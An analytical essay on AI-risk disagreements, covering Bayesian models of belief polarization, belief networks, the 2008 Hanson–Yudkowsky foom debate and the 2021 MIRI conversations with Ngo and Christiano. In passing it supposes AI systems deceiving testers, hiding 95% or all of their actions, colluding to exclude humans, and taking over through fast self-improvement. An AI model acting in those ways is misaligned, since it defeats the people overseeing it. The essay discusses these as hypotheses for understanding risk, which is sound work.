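They disagree about all five claims. A list would therefore contain five disagreements, although all of them come from the disagreement about W.

Suppose some of the five claims turn out to be true. Each one that does multiplies both people's odds on W by four, because each claim is four times as likely if W is true as if W is false.

| Claims that have turned out true | Doubter's credence in W | Believer's credence in W |
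|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 90% |
| One | 31% | 97% |
| Two | 64% | 99% |
| Three | 88% | 99.8% |
| All five | 99% | 99.99% |

After one "yes", the doubter still thinks W is probably false. If the two checked the claims one by one with Sabien's method, asking whether each claim alone would change the doubter's mind, they would find no crux. But all five together would raise the doubter's confidence in W from 10% to 99%. Tyre's Moon example has a similar structure, with many reasons that all depend on one assumption.

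Someone who had only the list would also underestimate the doubter's probability that all five claims are true. Multiplying the five 26% probabilities together gives 0.12%. The doubter's actual figure is 3.3%, about 28 times higher, because the claims tend to be true together if W is true.

The result depends on the answers pointing clearly one way. If three claims turn out true and two false, the doubter reaches only 31%, the same as after a single "yes". The calculation also assumes that the five claims are related only through W. If all five were about the same company, five "yes" answers might be little more evidence than one. Both people must also accept the 80% and 20% figures, so they must already agree on what the evidence would mean.

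### How the same evidence can move people apart

In that example, each "yes" raises both people's credence in W, so the evidence can't move them in opposite directions. In other networks it can, even when both people reason correctly. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives a simple case. Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and agree that white is winning. Alice concludes that Smith is the better player, because she thinks Smith has the white pieces. Bob thinks Jones has them and concludes the opposite. They agree about the board and about what makes a good player, and neither has reasoned incorrectly.

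Jern and colleagues studied small networks with a hypothesis, a piece of evidence and, in all but the simplest, one background factor. They assumed that two people accept the same links and conditional probabilities, and differ only in their starting beliefs. If the background factor can affect the evidence only through the hypothesis, the evidence must shift both people's belief in the hypothesis in the same direction. If the background factor can affect the evidence by another route, as the choice of colours does in the chess game, their beliefs can move apart.

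They suggest that something like this may explain an older experiment on nuclear power, in which supporters and opponents read the same account of a real breakdown that had been safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents that it was unsafe. The supporters may have expected breakdowns and taken the containment as a good sign, while the opponents may have seen any breakdown as a sign of danger.

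It is easy to construct a similar case for AI. Suppose that a company catches one of its models deceiving its testers and stops it before release. Two people agree on how likely such a catch would be in four situations, with these made-up probabilities:

| | Advanced AI is controllable | Advanced AI is not controllable |
|---|---|---|
| Companies test carefully | 60% | 20% |
| Companies test carelessly | 10% | 50% |

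If testers catch a problem in an AI system, that is a good sign when the testing was careful, because an uncontrollable system would usually get past them. It is a bad sign when the testing was careless, because the testers would hardly have noticed anything unless there was a lot wrong.

The optimist is 90% sure that companies test carefully and gives a 20% chance that advanced AI is not controllable. For the optimist, the probability of a catch is

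0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% = 23% if AI is not controllable

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55% if it is.

The optimist therefore finds the news reassuring and lowers their probability that AI is not controllable from 20% to 9%. The pessimist starts at 60% and is only 10% sure that companies test carefully. On those beliefs, a catch is 47% likely if AI is not controllable and 15% likely if it is, so the pessimist moves from 60% to 82%. Both accepted the same table, learned the same fact and followed the rules of probability, but the gap between them grew from 40 percentage points to about 73.

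Arguing about the incident won't help these two people. They need to discuss how carefully companies test their AI, which may not be on either person's list of cruxes because it isn't directly about whether AI is controllable. The Forecasting Research Institute later found real questions about AI whose answers would widen a disagreement.

How often this happens outside invented examples is uncertain. Jern and colleagues assigned random probabilities to the three kinds of network that allow people to move apart, and ran 20,000 trials for each setting. The two simulated people moved apart in about 5–12% of trials. The effect therefore doesn't need carefully chosen numbers, but probabilities in real disputes aren't random, so the rate there could differ.

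The three psychologists also tested whether people reason this way, in an online experiment with 417 participants and invented diseases. A doctor might see two test results that can't both be right, one for a disease the doctor thinks is common and one for a rare disease of a different class. The doctor should suspect the second result, and so become more confident about the class they already favoured. In a worked example, two doctors with opposite opinions see the same two results, and each goes from 65% to 82% confidence in their own opinion.

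When the researchers pointed out the conflict and asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% of participants in this situation became more confident, compared with 22% in a control group whose results named only the class of disease. Without that question, the most common response was to become less confident. So people's background beliefs influenced them in the way the theory recommends, but many participants didn't follow the theory.

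### Whether drawing nodes favours the few-cruxes answer

Drawing the debate as a set of boxes may itself make it appear to come down to a few cruxes. Each box needs a claim that someone can state, and Cottier and Shah picked claims because they seemed to be key points of disagreement. They also had to fit everything on a page. If the disagreement came from a hundred minor considerations, the diagram would have left out almost all of them.

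They also left out the premises that AI safety researchers mostly share. That was sensible in a diagram for those researchers, but people outside the field may think the risk is low because they reject one of those premises.

General doubts are also hard to represent in a diagram. Martin, Chrisman and Englander describe a common objection to arguments for AI risk, which is that abstract arguments with many steps often turn out to be wrong, even if the objector can find no specific flaw. They suspect that this general scepticism helps explain why the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament stayed unconvinced even though they agreed with the experts on many forecasts about AI. To allow for such doubts, their model lets users decide how much weight to give Carlsmith's argument and how much to give broader considerations, but they admit that combining the two in any deep way seems almost impossible.

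But even a network with very few nodes doesn't have to contain a crux. Suppose a pessimist gives each of Carlsmith's six steps a 90% chance, and an optimist gives each a 50% chance. Their estimates of the risk are then 53% and 1.6%. If the optimist adopts the pessimist's view on any one step, the optimist's estimate rises only to 2.8%. The disagreement is spread evenly over all six steps, as expected under the many-judgments answer.

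A network can also include a worldview. Jern and colleagues represent worldview as a node in their model of how Christians and sceptics respond to a challenge to Christian belief, and the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project put general expectations about AI at the start of its model. So a network is compatible with any of the three answers, depending on its links and probabilities. Drawing the network also makes omissions easier to spot, which is how readers noticed that Cottier and Shah had left out timelines and the behaviour of developers.

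The suspicion is therefore justified for the 2019 diagram, but not for belief networks in general. Cottier and Shah said the diagram was neither comprehensive nor nuanced enough to capture everyone's views, and they meant it to help researchers discuss their disagreements, not to measure them. A real test would be to replace the optimists' probability for one node with the pessimists', see how much of the gap between the two camps disappeared, and repeat this for every node. If one or two replacements closed most of the gap, that would be strong evidence that the disagreement comes down to a few cruxes.

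The test only works if both camps accept the same nodes and arrows, and judging by Carlsmith's reluctant reviewers, some people won't. Meyer (2025), in the thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, argues that each model in the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project represented only one worldview, so comparing two worldviews meant building two models. Meyer cites estimates of 200–400 hours of expert work per model and proposes using language models to extract the networks from what people have written. This would save a lot of work, but if the two networks had different nodes, there would be no matching probabilities to exchange.

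Models have helped opponents agree in other fields. According to Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 22 organisations, including oil companies, environmental groups and fishermen, were stuck for decades over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options, 20 of them agreed on a plan. But they only had to agree on what to do with the platforms, whereas people still dispute both the structure of AI risk scenarios and the values of the key parameters, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject.

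Researchers who use surveys avoid part of this difficulty. They still have to choose the questions, but they can wait for the answers and then link any two questions whose answers tend to go together.

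## The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In November and December 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. They also tried to trace their disagreement to its source. They debated the subject again live in 2011, and Yudkowsky's institute later published the whole exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

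Hanson and Yudkowsky were better placed than most people to find a crux. Both thought that AI would probably arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. Both also believed that rational people shouldn't simply agree to disagree. According to a theorem, two ideal reasoners who start from the same beliefs can't knowingly go on disagreeing, so Hanson and Yudkowsky had a reason to look for the source of their disagreement.

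Yudkowsky expected an event he called "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay that compares the two men's predictions, quotes him defining it as an increase in capability that is both fast, taking weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and local, so that one AI ends up far smarter than anything else around. Hanson put the chance of a sudden, local takeoff by a hand-coded AI below 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

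### Hanson's case from economic history

Hanson reasoned from the history of growth, which by his count had sped up sharply perhaps four times: with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. The pattern suggested another speed-up within the next century, after which the world economy might double every week to every month. He gave a probability of a quarter to a half that the pattern would fail. Even a monthly doubling would multiply the economy about 4,000 times in a year, so he accepted that change could be very fast, but he doubted that one project would leave everyone else behind.

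Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most of the world's industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave a famous demonstration of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If self-improving tools could put a small group far ahead, Engelbart's team had an excellent chance, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

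Knowledge also spreads. When life began, one form seems to have eliminated every rival, but farming and industry left much more room for latecomers. Hanson thought this was mainly because people could copy one another by then, and he expected AI developers to do the same.

By the end of the debate, Hanson was putting his case in terms of architecture, the most important and least modular features of a mind, and content, the many small pieces of knowledge and skill that it accumulates. He argued that if AIs improve mainly by adding content, and developers can share it, the whole industry will grow together. One project could get far ahead only by finding one powerful architectural insight after another. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would make it about a million times more powerful, but Hanson guessed that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude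 to take over the world. To do that in a week, it would have to double its power every two and a half hours.

Yudkowsky replied that he instead imagined some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point. The AI would then grow by two to six orders of magnitude until it could build molecular machines, and grow further after that.

### Yudkowsky's case from optimization

Yudkowsky was interested in optimization, the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities, and thought economic growth was the wrong thing to measure. Someone who jumbled the parts of a car at random would almost never get anything that moves, so a process that reliably produces cars must be a powerful optimizer. Natural selection is an optimizer too, but it needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, whereas a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

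In both cases, the thing that does the designing hardly changes. Natural selection produces cats, which don't improve natural selection in turn. Scientists make discoveries that lead to more discoveries, but they do it with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. Yudkowsky knew of a few exceptions, such as sex, which changed how natural selection works, and science, which changed how people think. He believed everything went faster after each of them. An AI that understood its own design could make such changes repeatedly.

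He illustrated this with a deliberately simple model. Suppose that computer speed doubles for every 18 months that researchers spend thinking about it, and that the researchers themselves run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months, the third four and a half, and so on:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

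Computer speed would become infinite after three years. In Yudkowsky's notation, y is the time the researchers have experienced and t is time in the outside world. Speed grows as e^y, so dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which becomes infinite when t reaches C.

Yudkowsky said that the scenario wasn't realistic and that physical limits would stop the speedup. He also thought it left out the most interesting possibility, that the researchers would become smarter as well as faster. Hanson objected that it also left out nearly everything else, including diminishing returns. He argued that dozens of factors speed one another up in a real economy, and the usual result is still steady exponential growth. For a foom, or runaway self-improvement, the feedback loop would have to be much stronger than everything working against it.

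Yudkowsky used human evolution as evidence that returns don't diminish too soon. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, yet a human can do far more than four chimpanzees, and natural selection didn't need exponentially more time for each step. Our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, whereas an AI could get thousands of times more hardware in minutes by taking over other computers. Hanson said he didn't yet understand the argument from chimpanzees. He accepted that natural selection is a stupid designer and has left a lot to improve, but said this doesn't show how quickly anyone could find the improvements, just as a person can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to build a car.

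For growth to stay local, it must also be hard for AIs to learn from one another. Yudkowsky argued that two AIs with different designs would in effect think in different languages. He pointed out that programmers in 2008 almost never bought ready-made knowledge to plug into a new AI program. Hanson thought this was a habit of academics, and that commercial developers try much harder to follow common standards.

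### Whether history can test the theory

Hanson tried to check Yudkowsky's theory against the past. If changes to the designer matter most, growth should have sped up most when human culture began, and less when people invented writing and science. But the speed-ups that came with humans, farming and industry seemed similar in size. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

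Yudkowsky was surprised, because he had never thought to derive predictions like these. He answered that growth is a poor measure of how well evolution is searching. Suppose a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better. If the supply of rabbits is fixed, the land will support fewer wolves, even though evolution has produced a better hunter. He was right about the wolves, but his answer meant that the most obvious data couldn't be used to test his theory. Hanson replied that he hoped there was some other data Yudkowsky could connect his ideas to, if not the historical record.

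By this point they were arguing about which abstractions to trust. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson explained that an abstraction ignores some details to bring out others, and that the right one depends on the purpose. Someone carrying a hammer around should think about its weight and volume, but its colour and texture matter more for hanging it on the wall. Hanson trusted the abstractions of growth economics for thinking about the arrival of machine minds, since thousands of researchers had been testing them for decades. In "Test Near, Apply Far", he wrote that it is "way too easy" to invent new abstractions, so they should prove useful on familiar cases before anyone applies them to the distant future.

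Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that the choice of abstraction can decide the argument in advance. Someone who puts brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category has already made most of the case that AI will resemble the others. He trusted a trend only while its causes stayed the same. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, depends on human engineers thinking at human speed, so its past is a poor guide to a world in which engineers think a million times faster. For such events, he preferred to reason directly about causes and to draw only rough conclusions where the arguments strongly favored one side.

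Yudkowsky's favourite precedent was the origin of life, because an observer who had seen only stars and rocks would have had no trend from which to predict squirrels. He asked Hanson how someone who used only tested abstractions could have foreseen human intelligence. Hanson admitted that such an observer might not have had enough evidence to predict it well.

This was an important concession. Hanson's rule protects well against bad theories, which are far more common than good ones, but it will also miss the rare event that really is new. How much that matters depends on whether AI is such an event, which is what Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about.

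### Where each man located the disagreement

In early December, Hanson and Yudkowsky both asked why they still disagreed. Yudkowsky began with "Is That Your True Rejection?", the post whose idea Sabien later used in double crux. People often told Yudkowsky that they didn't believe him because he had no PhD, but he doubted that getting one would change their minds. Eric Drexler, who had predicted molecular machines, had faced the same complaint. He spent six years writing up the technical details and got his doctorate, but as far as Yudkowsky had heard, the people who had complained were no more convinced.

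Yudkowsky concluded that when two rational people still disagree after their first exchange, the real reasons are probably hard to explain or expose, because they would already have dealt with anything simple. The reasons he suggested included intuitions, habits of thought picked up from a profession, and pride. Hanson replied that there need not be one true objection, since many factors can combine to produce an estimate. Lewis made much the same point about cruxes nine years later.

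The next day, in "Wrapping Up", Hanson wrote that the real sticking point seemed to be locality. He suspected that the disagreement came down to how powerful architecture is in AI and how quickly people can find insights into it. Yudkowsky published "True Sources of Disagreement" a day later. He had been asking himself how much of the AI problem reduces to large insights and how much is unavoidable detail, which is nearly the same question. Within a few days he answered that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insights. Hanson expected content to matter more.

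Hanson and Yudkowsky found a proposition that they disagreed about and both thought important, but they couldn't agree on how to decide whether it was true. Hanson looked at the record of AI research, where he saw people recycling a few architectural ideas, while Yudkowsky considered how far humans had come from chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky thought a deeper problem was that Hanson's models filled the future with "black boxes", workers much like humans but cheaper, when the important thing was what would happen once someone redesigned the mind inside. Hanson found this odd, because people usually accuse economists of leaving too much humanity out. He thought economists could treat improvements to minds like improvements to any other product. In "What Core Argument?" he returned to the growth rate and wrote that there was "just not much there". Yudkowsky had described how slow neurons are and how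 vast the space of possible minds is, but Hanson couldn't see what this implied about architecture and content.

Even if they had settled the question about architecture, they might not have agreed about the danger. If Hanson had been convinced that a few insights could carry one AI far ahead, he would have had much more reason to worry. But if Yudkowsky had been convinced that they couldn't, he would still have feared that a community of AIs would improve together, leave humans behind and then agree to exclude them. Hanson thought AIs would hesitate to do this because they would depend on the same property rights to keep the peace among themselves. Architecture was therefore a crux for both men about local takeoff, but mainly for Hanson about catastrophe.

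### A disagreement about evidence

Their claims about AI are easier to judge when they are set apart from the rule each man used to judge evidence.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| How sudden will takeoff be? | Within a few years, the world economy starts doubling every week to every month | One AI rises within about a week, or perhaps two years |
| How local will it be? | Many developers and their AIs advance together | One AI leaves the rest behind |
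| What drives AI progress? | Mostly a great deal of shared content | Mostly deep insights into architecture |
| When should people trust a new abstraction? | After it has worked on familiar cases | When it describes the underlying causes and the support is lopsided |

Events could show whether Hanson or Yudkowsky is right about AI. It would be harder to tell from events whose forecasting rule is better, because one bad forecast wouldn't refute a rule that usually works.

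Hanson's rule against untested abstractions also mattered more to Yudkowsky's case than to his own. Yudkowsky wrote that if Hanson rejected every untested abstraction, there wouldn't be much left to talk about. Hanson could have given up the rule and kept his other objections, such as diminishing returns and the factors missing from Yudkowsky's model. Yudkowsky suspected that the rule wasn't Hanson's real reason for disagreeing. Hanson had once written a paper on economic growth with machine workers, which also applied a model to a world nobody had seen. Yudkowsky thought his own model of researchers running on computers was at least as well grounded as Hanson's.

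Hanson said that specialists in economic growth were in the best position to judge. Yudkowsky objected that these specialists had only ever studied humans. They discussed finding a referee, and Hanson suggested a colleague who worked on intelligence and growth. Yudkowsky first wanted to know whether Hanson and the colleague had already talked about the subject, and the colleague turned out to have read Hanson's paper and liked it. Fogelin's baseball fans can settle an argument by checking a record book, but Hanson and Yudkowsky would first have had to agree on who was qualified to judge.

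*Analyzing disagreements*, a page on a personal wiki, describes a puzzle. Whether AI is dangerous is a question of fact, so the evidence should mostly point one way, yet there seem to be strong arguments on both sides. The 2008 debate may help explain this, because each man's case looked strong by his own standard. Hanson saw Yudkowsky's case as an untested theory, while Yudkowsky thought Hanson was relying on a trend whose causes were about to change.

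### Evidence that arrives too late

If Hanson is right, people can safely wait, because developers and their insurers will notice problems as AI improves, test for them and slow down when necessary. He has continued to argue along these lines. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his view that efforts at control work best when people have experience with real systems, and that nobody in 1500 could have done much to control twentieth-century weapons or organisations.

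Yudkowsky thought that by the time people had the relevant experience, they might be unable to use it. He pointed out that in a mass of plutonium just past the critical point, neutron output can double in a tenth of a second and kill people before they can react. When he allowed that a takeoff might last two years, Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that its makers might manage to keep it secret.

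Years without a takeoff would not settle the disagreement. Suppose Yudkowsky gives a local takeoff a 10% chance and Hanson gives it 1%, and both agree that if it happens, it is equally likely to happen in any of the next hundred years. After fifty years without one, both should halve their odds, which lowers their probabilities to about 5.3% and 0.5%. Yudkowsky's odds would still be eleven times Hanson's, because each year without a takeoff is equally strong evidence for both of them. A takeoff would settle the argument, but perhaps too late for anyone to prepare.

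This asymmetry is a reason to prepare early, but it doesn't make a takeoff more likely. Preparation can also be dangerous. Hanson warned that most people would treat a plan to build an AI that takes over the world as an act of war, even if its makers said the AI would be benevolent.

Some useful evidence could arrive before a takeoff, because Yudkowsky said what would count against his theory. If programmers smoothly improved an AI to average human ability, that would be some evidence against it. If they pushed the AI past the smartest humans and it still improved smoothly, without an explosion, his analysis would be wrong. But nobody could complete these tests until AI was close to the level he considered dangerous.

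### What has happened since

Their smaller predictions about how people would build AI have been easier to check. Hanson guessed that computer emulations of human brains would come first. He called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and he admired Cyc, a project to program common-sense knowledge into a computer. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was a dead end, but he was "emphatically not" using neural networks either. He expected a well-designed mind to need less data and computation than a human, and he made fun of people who hoped to solve AI by hitting it with a big enough rock.

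The question about architecture and content was the nearest thing to a shared crux in 2008, and both men can claim some support from how AI has developed since. Today's leading systems are neural networks with fairly general architectures, which companies train on human writing using enormous amounts of computing power. Yudkowsky can point out that this general method worked far better than hand-entered facts. But it needed an immense amount of content, and Hanson had said AI would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Several companies also sell rival systems, which is closer to the industry he described.

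Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that deep learning advanced much faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson. He took this error as a sign that reality can be more extreme than his arguments require, so it did not make him less worried. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), he still maintained in January 2026 that everyone will die if anyone builds a black-box superintelligence.

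Hanson defended his side again in a 2024 debate. His opponent had practised arguing Hanson's position beforehand but couldn't fully anticipate his answers. In *Robin Hanson AI X Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, the opponent calls Hanson's view a "reinforced lattice" of claims and beliefs that support one another. If that is accurate, refuting any one claim would do little to weaken the view, as we would expect from Lewis's account of careful thinkers.

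Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky seems to have published a verdict on the 2008 debate in 2025 or 2026. In 2021, Yudkowsky debated sudden takeoff again, this time with opponents who worked on AI safety.

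## The conversations between Yudkowsky, Ngo and Christiano in 2021

In 2021 Yudkowsky argued with Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano, whose views were much closer to his own than Hanson's were. From September to November, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hosted written conversations between them and other AI safety researchers on the chat service Discord, and then published the transcripts. All three took the danger from AI seriously and knew what a crux was, and they set out to find theirs. If people like this can't find a few decisive propositions, others will probably find it harder.

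Before publication, Yudkowsky asked readers not to describe any of his arguments as his main one, because each opponent doubts something different and he argues about that. A transcript therefore shows where Ngo or Christiano disagreed with him, which may not be what his own view depends on.

### Hard thinking and dangerous goals

Ngo and Yudkowsky began on 5 September, with MIRI's Nate Soares as moderator. Yudkowsky expected, at best, three months to two years between the first AGI and when too many people could build one that destroys the world. During that time, someone would have to use an AGI for a "pivotal act" that prevents this. His stock example was to build tiny machines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He didn't recommend this, but it showed how drastic the act would have to be.

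Ngo agreed that it would be very hard to align an arbitrarily capable AI, but he hoped AIs would be doing most of the work by then. He suggested alignment research as the pivotal act. Yudkowsky replied that this would require an AI to think about especially dangerous subjects, such as AI code and human psychology. Sixteen minutes into the conversation, Ngo said this seemed to be a crux for him.

They then tried to work out why such thinking would be dangerous. Ngo thought an AI could understand the world much better than humans do and still be less "agentic", meaning less inclined to pursue large goals over long periods. He asked whether this was a crux for Yudkowsky, who didn't say yes or no. Yudkowsky thought that hard problems require a search for actions that lead to high-scoring outcomes, which he called consequentialism, and that a strong enough search is dangerous whatever carries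 it out. His analogy was that nobody can build a system that drives red cars well but is nowhere near driving blue ones, because the two skills have too much in common. He believed that doing science and taking over the world also have more in common than people realise.

Ngo expected that an AI trained only to prove theorems could far surpass humans without having any goals in the outside world, and Yudkowsky thought this was plausible. Yudkowsky said that if a computer-checkable proof could save the world, he would want researchers to drop everything else and work on that. But he knew of no such proof, so their agreement about theorems didn't bring them any closer on alignment research. Alignment research would require an AI to form hypotheses about the real world, plan experiments and produce work that humans can judge.

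Ngo replied that these are matters of degree. An AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours might lose track of what it was doing if it ran for a month, because nothing in its training had rewarded a long memory. Yudkowsky recalled a language model that had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (word fragments) and then handled passages of about 4,000.

Ngo and Yudkowsky also appealed to human evolution. Ngo argued that evolution had shaped human brains very little for science and a lot for seeking power, so an AI should be able to match Einstein at science well before it could take over the world. Yudkowsky broadly accepted this, but thought that anyone who didn't know what the two abilities have in common would overestimate how far apart they can be. Ngo answered that ignorance can also cause the opposite error, because people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together.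 Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example of someone who has never heard of eyes and ears and assumes that any mind that can see can also hear. Each accepted that the bias the other described exists, but neither could show which bias was larger.

Soares suggested that one crux was whether an AI capable of a pivotal act would, by default, use its outputs to steer the future. Ngo accepted this for alignment research but not for every pivotal act. Yudkowsky didn't say whether it was a crux for him.

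On 8 September Ngo proposed another design, an AI that only writes plans for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky conceded that this might be somewhat safer, but said that someone could describe the real world to it as another of these situations, and its plans would then be as dangerous as any other AI's. He compared such proposals to perpetual motion machines, because whenever he refuted one, people came back with a more complicated design. He thought they would have to work through exercises to see the general principle, but he didn't know which exercises to give them.

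Ngo couldn't test whether a claim was a crux when Yudkowsky said he was unable to convey it, which is a serious problem for the double crux method.

### What makes a deep theory credible

In their next session, Ngo pointed out that Yudkowsky had emphasised self-improvement in 2008, and that AI had since become far more capable without it. He suggested that consequentialism might be another powerful idea that mattered less than Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky replied that he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject. His claim was about what happens once an AI is smart enough to improve itself, and he thought it still held. Ngo answered that the argument had relied on a false, unstated premise that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant.

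Ngo then asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted. The theory describes an agent that weighs each possible outcome by its likelihood and by how much the agent wants it. Yudkowsky answered that people want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and act accordingly. For example, if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they look for another. Ngo objected that everyone knew this already. He argued that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they have already seen, and that scientists guard against this by testing predictions made in advance. He added that a deep theory should also be informative in unexpected places.

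Yudkowsky compared the theory to evolutionary psychology, which implies that humans will enjoy sex. Without evolution, there would be no particular reason for animals to enjoy reproducing more than rolling down hills, though a critic may call the prediction common sense. He also said that there were only two major examples of general optimization, natural selection and humans, and that people had already seen the results of both. He compared the situation to being lost in a forest, where a person has to guess which way is north without waiting for a tested theory of forests.

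Yudkowsky was right that old facts can support a theory. But they do so only if they would be more surprising on a rival theory. Human planning is strong evidence against the idea that minds have no goals, but Ngo didn't hold that idea. He believed that an AI could be more or less goal-directed, depending on its training. He would also expect people to plan, so Yudkowsky's examples did little to decide between their views.

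Yudkowsky had a fair complaint of his own, that people demanded advance predictions very selectively. Ngo had asked him to respond to *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by Christiano, and Yudkowsky wondered whether Ngo had also asked what its theories had predicted in advance.

Soares thought Yudkowsky and Ngo might disagree about which conclusions people may draw from which observations. He called this a "meta-crux" and thought it might explain why Yudkowsky was so much more confident than Ngo. A few minutes later they moved on to how governments would respond to AI. By the end Ngo hadn't changed his mind much, though he expected to shift somewhat after further thought. He said the crux now seemed to depend to a surprising extent on the speed of takeoff.

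The discussion had moved from alignment research to consequentialism, then to standards of evidence and finally to takeoff, without settling any of them. When Ngo wrote out his own case on 25 September, he started from a different kind of evidence: AIs with very little generality had already met several of the field's grand challenges.

### Gradual and sudden takeoff

Christiano expected a gradual takeoff, meaning that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He and Yudkowsky discussed this test on 14 September. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. World output was growing by 3–4% a year, which doubles it about every twenty years. Christiano therefore expected several years of extraordinary growth before anything faster, while Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% until "everybody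 falls over dead".

A gradual takeoff can still be fast and dangerous. Christiano imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research, doubling it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the last, the whole process would take two years. Yudkowsky's 2008 model of researchers who run on their own computers follows much the same pattern. The two men disagreed mostly about what the world would look like before that point.

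Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one and make a lot of money from it. If a system can improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one would already have done so in a month. In his view, big jumps happen when a large company enters a field that a few individuals had been working on. He expected that by the time AGI was close, companies would have invested trillions of dollars and found all the easy improvements.

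Yudkowsky replied that a small change in design can have an enormous effect. As in 2008, he gave the example of chimpanzees, which have perhaps 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of humanity's impact. In a nuclear pile, where each generation of neutrons produces the next, the reaction shrinks about 22,000-fold over ten thousand generations if each is 0.999 times the size of the last, and grows by about the same factor if each is 1.001 times the size. Incentives can also change abruptly, since an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave, whereas one that can hide everything does not.

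Christiano thought chimpanzees were a poor guide to AI, because evolution didn't select them for usefulness and AI companies will be trying to make useful AI. He and Yudkowsky were still arguing about what human evolution implies in a later session. Christiano wanted to measure how well AIs do particular tasks, such as improving AI without human help, while Yudkowsky thought that above some level "things go whooosh".

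Rob Bensinger of MIRI made a related point when Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who worked on forecasting AI, discussed the history of inventions. He asked them to suppose that some undiscovered algorithm could do science as well as a human without enormous computing power. Whether one exists is a fact about the world, and he didn't see how the rarity of high-impact inventions was relevant to that. Hanson's argument from economic history had raised much the same difficulty.

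### Why they could hardly find anything to bet on

Christiano wanted to test their disagreement with predictions. He complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events had surprised people with views like Christiano's, without saying in advance what he expected. But their theories differed most about the last few years before a catastrophe. Yudkowsky compared AI to a rocket rising through a turbulent atmosphere, and said he was confident only about what happens once it is above the turbulence.

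They considered several nearer events:

- **Income from coding assistants.** Christiano guessed that OpenAI's Codex would start at under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky wouldn't be surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if it leapt ahead in two. He might have bet on "literally anything else" but steady doubling, but Christiano wouldn't have been surprised by stagnation either.
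- **The chip maker Nvidia.** Christiano expected its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Yudkowsky had no opposing prediction.
- **Self-driving cars.** Christiano thought they would probably be in wide use before AI became dangerous, and Yudkowsky was doubtful. He put this down to a disagreement about how soon AGI would arrive.
- **World growth of 10% in one year.** Christiano thought this was very likely at some point before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky could win the bet only when the world was about to end.

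Yudkowsky's opinion of regulation ruled out many other possibilities. He thought governments would keep most useful AI off the market, so even remarkable inventions wouldn't show up in world output. Christiano mainly concluded from the evening that Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a very profitable AI, but did think someone might do so with a lethal one. This removed the easiest way to measure a sudden jump.

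Yudkowsky suspected that the discussion of output hid an important crux. Christiano could accept a crux that made no difference to what they expected to see, but he said that Yudkowsky then shouldn't claim that his worldview had made great predictions.

### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found a prediction they disagreed about. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if AI suddenly got much better at proving theorems and then won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Christiano would have been very surprised if that happened.

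Christiano at first put the chance of a gold by the end of 2025 below 4%. He raised his figure to 8% after looking through ten years of contest papers and finding that in some years four correct answers are enough for a gold. A public forecasting site also gave about 8%, and Yudkowsky doubled that to at least 16%. In early 2022 Christiano wrote down the terms. An AI built before the contest had to reach the gold standard in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the contest's time limits. The developers didn't have to release the AI.

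The two men staked credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given the event twice the probability that Christiano did. If none did, Christiano would have given that outcome only slightly more probability than Yudkowsky:

16% / 8% = 2

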